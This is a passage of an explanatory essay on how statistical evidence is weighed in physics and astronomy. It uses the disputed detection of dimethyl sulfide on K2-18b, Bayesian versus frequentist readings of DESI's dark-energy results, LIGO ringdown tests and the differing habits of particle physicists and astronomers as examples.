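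The final area was still larger, with a significance of 4.4σ. This corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 90,000, the chance that a normally distributed value falls at least 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. The significance ranged from 3.4σ to more than 5σ, depending on how much of the signal was discarded. This test assumes less than the full analysis, but it still relies on general relativity for the early part of the signal and on a standard formula for the area of a black hole.

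In another test, the data contained almost no information about one of the quantities being measured. A newly merged black hole rings like a bell, and general relativity predicts the pitch of each tone and how fast it fades. Abac and colleagues let one tone depart from the prediction. The data limited its pitch to within about 30% of the predicted value, but the posterior for its rate of fading covered the whole range the prior allowed. An interval for that rate would therefore have mostly reflected the prior.

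### A possible sign of life on K2-18b

The planet K2-18b has 8.6 times the mass of Earth and orbits a small red star every 33 days. When it passes in front of the star, some starlight goes through its atmosphere, where each kind of molecule absorbs particular wavelengths. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, April 2025) reported evidence for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a closely related molecule (DMDS), or both. On Earth, these gases come mainly from marine life.

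The new evidence came from a single 2.7-hour transit, which the James Webb Space Telescope observed in mid-infrared light. Madhusudhan and colleagues reported a significance of 3.4σ against a featureless spectrum, and 3σ for at least one of the two molecules.

Many readers would take 3σ to mean that the molecules are there with a probability of 99.7%. The underlying result was a Bayes factor of about 20. Astronomers often convert Bayes factors into σ with a formula for the largest Bayes factor that a p-value can support,

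B = −1/(e p ln p).

A p-value of 0.003, or about 3σ, gives a Bayes factor B of about 20. This raises the probability that the molecules are present to 95% for someone who started at 50%, and to 17% for someone who started at 1%. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) recommends quoting the betting odds instead and letting readers decide whether they would take the bet.

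The Bayes factor also depended on which molecules the researchers considered. They measured the evidence for a molecule by removing it from the model and checking how much worse the model did. Removing it makes little difference if another molecule in the model absorbs at similar wavelengths and can explain the same data, so leaving such substitutes out of the model can make the molecule seem necessary. *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?* (2025) points out that the 3σ figure came from a model with a selected list of molecules, and argues that leaving out the alternatives raised the significance.

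Suppose an astronomer gives DMS and a featureless spectrum prior probabilities of 50% each. If the data are 20 times as probable under DMS as under a featureless spectrum, the posterior probability of DMS is 95%. If five other molecules would explain the same data equally well, and the astronomer divides the 50% prior for DMS equally among all six, the probability that one of them is responsible is still 95%, but the probability that it is DMS falls to 16%.

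Later analyses included more molecules and processed the data in other ways. Luque (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined the transit with earlier near-infrared observations, using three programs to process the data and two to analyse the spectrum. The preference for DMS or DMDS was weak, resulted from limiting the number of molecules, and shifted with small changes in the processing. An earlier hint of DMS in the near-infrared data was just as fragile. Madhusudhan and colleagues reported that its significance fell from 2.4σ to below 1σ when they allowed for offsets between the telescope's detectors.

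*K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) describes a search for 650 molecules that found evidence of at least 2.7σ for many of them, including some that few people had thought to look for. *The atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2026) cites several studies that reproduce the spectra with simpler molecules. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains the planet's atmosphere without dimethyl sulfide (DMS), using new laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared light.

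The original team has also answered the suspicion that the signal is noise or an instrument fault. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, analysed the spectra of ten planets in the same way and searched each for more than 150 molecules. An instrument fault should produce similar features in the spectra of all kinds of planet, but the team found hints of complex molecules only on K2-18b and two other planets, the three coolest of the ten.

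Three planets picked at random from the ten would be the three coolest only once in 120 times. This supports the team's case, and the other seven planets are a useful control for the large number of molecules tried. But earlier studies had reported hints on these same three planets, so the pattern was not predicted in advance. The best candidate molecules also differ from planet to planet. Binet and colleagues conclude that molecules probably caused the features but that identifying them will take more observations.

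As of September 2026, nobody has established that K2-18b has dimethyl sulfide (DMS), let alone life. Even the team that made the claim describes the signs of DMS as potential. Luque estimates that about 25 more mid-infrared transits would be needed to rule out a flat spectrum at 3σ if the best model with DMS or dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) is right. The planet transits once every 33 days, so this would take more than two years even if the telescope could observe every transit.

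Astronomers have misidentified a molecule on this planet before. In 2019, they inferred water vapour from Hubble Space Telescope data, but data from the Webb telescope, which covers more wavelengths, later showed that the apparent water features came from methane. Observing more transits with Hubble would have reduced the noise but not separated the two gases as well as the new wavelengths did.

### Is dark energy changing?

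Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to measure the expansion at different times.

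The usual alternative to the standard model describes dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density,

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. In 2025, the DESI team reported a preference for changing dark energy of up to 4.2σ when it combined its map with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a catalogue of exploding stars. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, analysed the same combinations with Bayes factors. The table gives their results as odds, assuming that the two models were equally probable beforehand. Every row after the first also includes the microwave background.

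| Data | DESI team's significance for changing dark energy | Bayesian odds |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7σ | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| No exploding stars | 3.1σ | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Pantheon+ catalogue | 2.8σ | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| Union3 catalogue | 3.8σ | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| DES-SN5YR catalogue | 4.2σ | 28 to 1 for changing |
| DES-Dovekie, a recalibration of DES-SN5YR | — | 1.3 to 1 for constant |

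The second row shows how the methods can disagree. The data are about 520 (e^6.25) times as probable under the best-fitting model with changing dark energy as under the best-fitting model with constant dark energy. Because the changing model has two extra parameters, the standard approximation gives a p-value of 1/520, or 0.0019, which is 3.1σ.

The Bayesian calculation instead averages the likelihood over the prior for w₀ and wₐ. Ong and colleagues let w₀ lie anywhere from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2, with equal probability. Most of these combinations fit badly, so averaging over them lowers the model's likelihood by a factor of about 900, which more than cancels its 520-fold advantage. They attribute the disagreement to Lindley's paradox.

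The width of this prior therefore accounts for much of the gap. Halving both ranges while keeping all the values that fit well would raise the average likelihood about fourfold and change the odds in the second row from 1.8 to 1 for constant dark energy to about 2.3 to 1 against it. Neither figure is strong evidence. A narrower prior can also weaken the evidence for changing dark energy if it favours values that fit the data less well. *How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) finds that the evidence for change is weaker with priors based on physical theory than with uniform priors.

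A wide prior is hard to defend as anyone's real opinion, since few physicists would have thought w₀ = −3 as plausible as w₀ = −0.9. But the p-value of 0.0019 is not the probability that dark energy is constant. *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy* (2025) rejects the view that the two methods disagree here.

Replacing DES-SN5YR with its recalibrated version changed the odds by far more than fourfold, from 28 to 1 for changing dark energy to 1.3 to 1 against it, a factor of about 37. The old catalogue conflicted with DESI's map at 2.95σ if dark energy was constant. Letting dark energy change removed most of that conflict, so the calculation favoured the more flexible model. Ong and colleagues did not include a model in which dark energy is constant and the old calibration is wrong. Such a model could also have explained the same evidence, much as other molecules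 are alternatives to DMS.

Whether dark energy changes over time is still an open question. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a new and larger catalogue adds to the evidence for change. Ong and colleagues' odds do not take this catalogue into account, because their analysis appeared six months earlier. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

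### Habits in astronomy and particle physics

Haußmann and colleagues observe that astronomers and cosmologists use Bayesian methods more often, while particle physicists have historically preferred confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. This is probably because the fields have different kinds of data. A particle collider produces huge numbers of collisions under controlled conditions, so a long-run error rate is something physicists can nearly observe. An astronomer studying one merger or one universe has less use for a statement about what would happen over many repetitions. Astronomers also have to estimate many unknowns together and often have earlier measurements to build on, both of which suit Bayesian methods.

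Particle physicists look for new particles in many places, which makes false alarms a serious problem. In 1,000 independent searches with nothing to find, a 3σ threshold would produce one or two false discoveries on average, and the usual 5σ threshold would produce about 0.0003. Ong and colleagues see the 5σ threshold as a correction adopted after experience with false claims, and argue that a Bayes factor automatically requires stronger data. This is true only if the prior is reasonably wide, and physicists can calculate a p-value without agreeing on a prior for a particle that may not exist.

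The choice of method often depends on the question as well as the field. To decide whether LIGO had detected anything, Abac and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of at most one per 100 years. This frequentist quantity suits the question because the detectors record noise all the time. To estimate the masses, they used a posterior. The DESI team, although its members are cosmologists, used a frequentist significance to report how strongly its data favored changing dark energy.

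An error rate would also be useful for the posteriors. LIGO and its partner observatories have detected hundreds of mergers, and about 90% of their 90% intervals should contain the true masses, but nobody can check this because there is no other way to measure the masses of these black holes. Researchers can add simulated signals to real noise and count how often the intervals contain the values they chose. This tests the software and the noise model but not the theory behind the waveforms.

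Famous cases cannot provide that error rate. GW250114 attracted attention because it was unusually clear, so it was probably easier to analyse than most signals. K2-18b and dark energy attracted attention because the claims were surprising, and such claims are probably wrong more often than routine ones. With a model containing only two molecules, Webb data on the giant planet WASP-39b gave evidence for sulphur dioxide about as strong as the evidence for DMS, but other instruments on the telescope also found the gas. A fair estimate of the rate would also have to include the forgotten claims with evidence of that strength.
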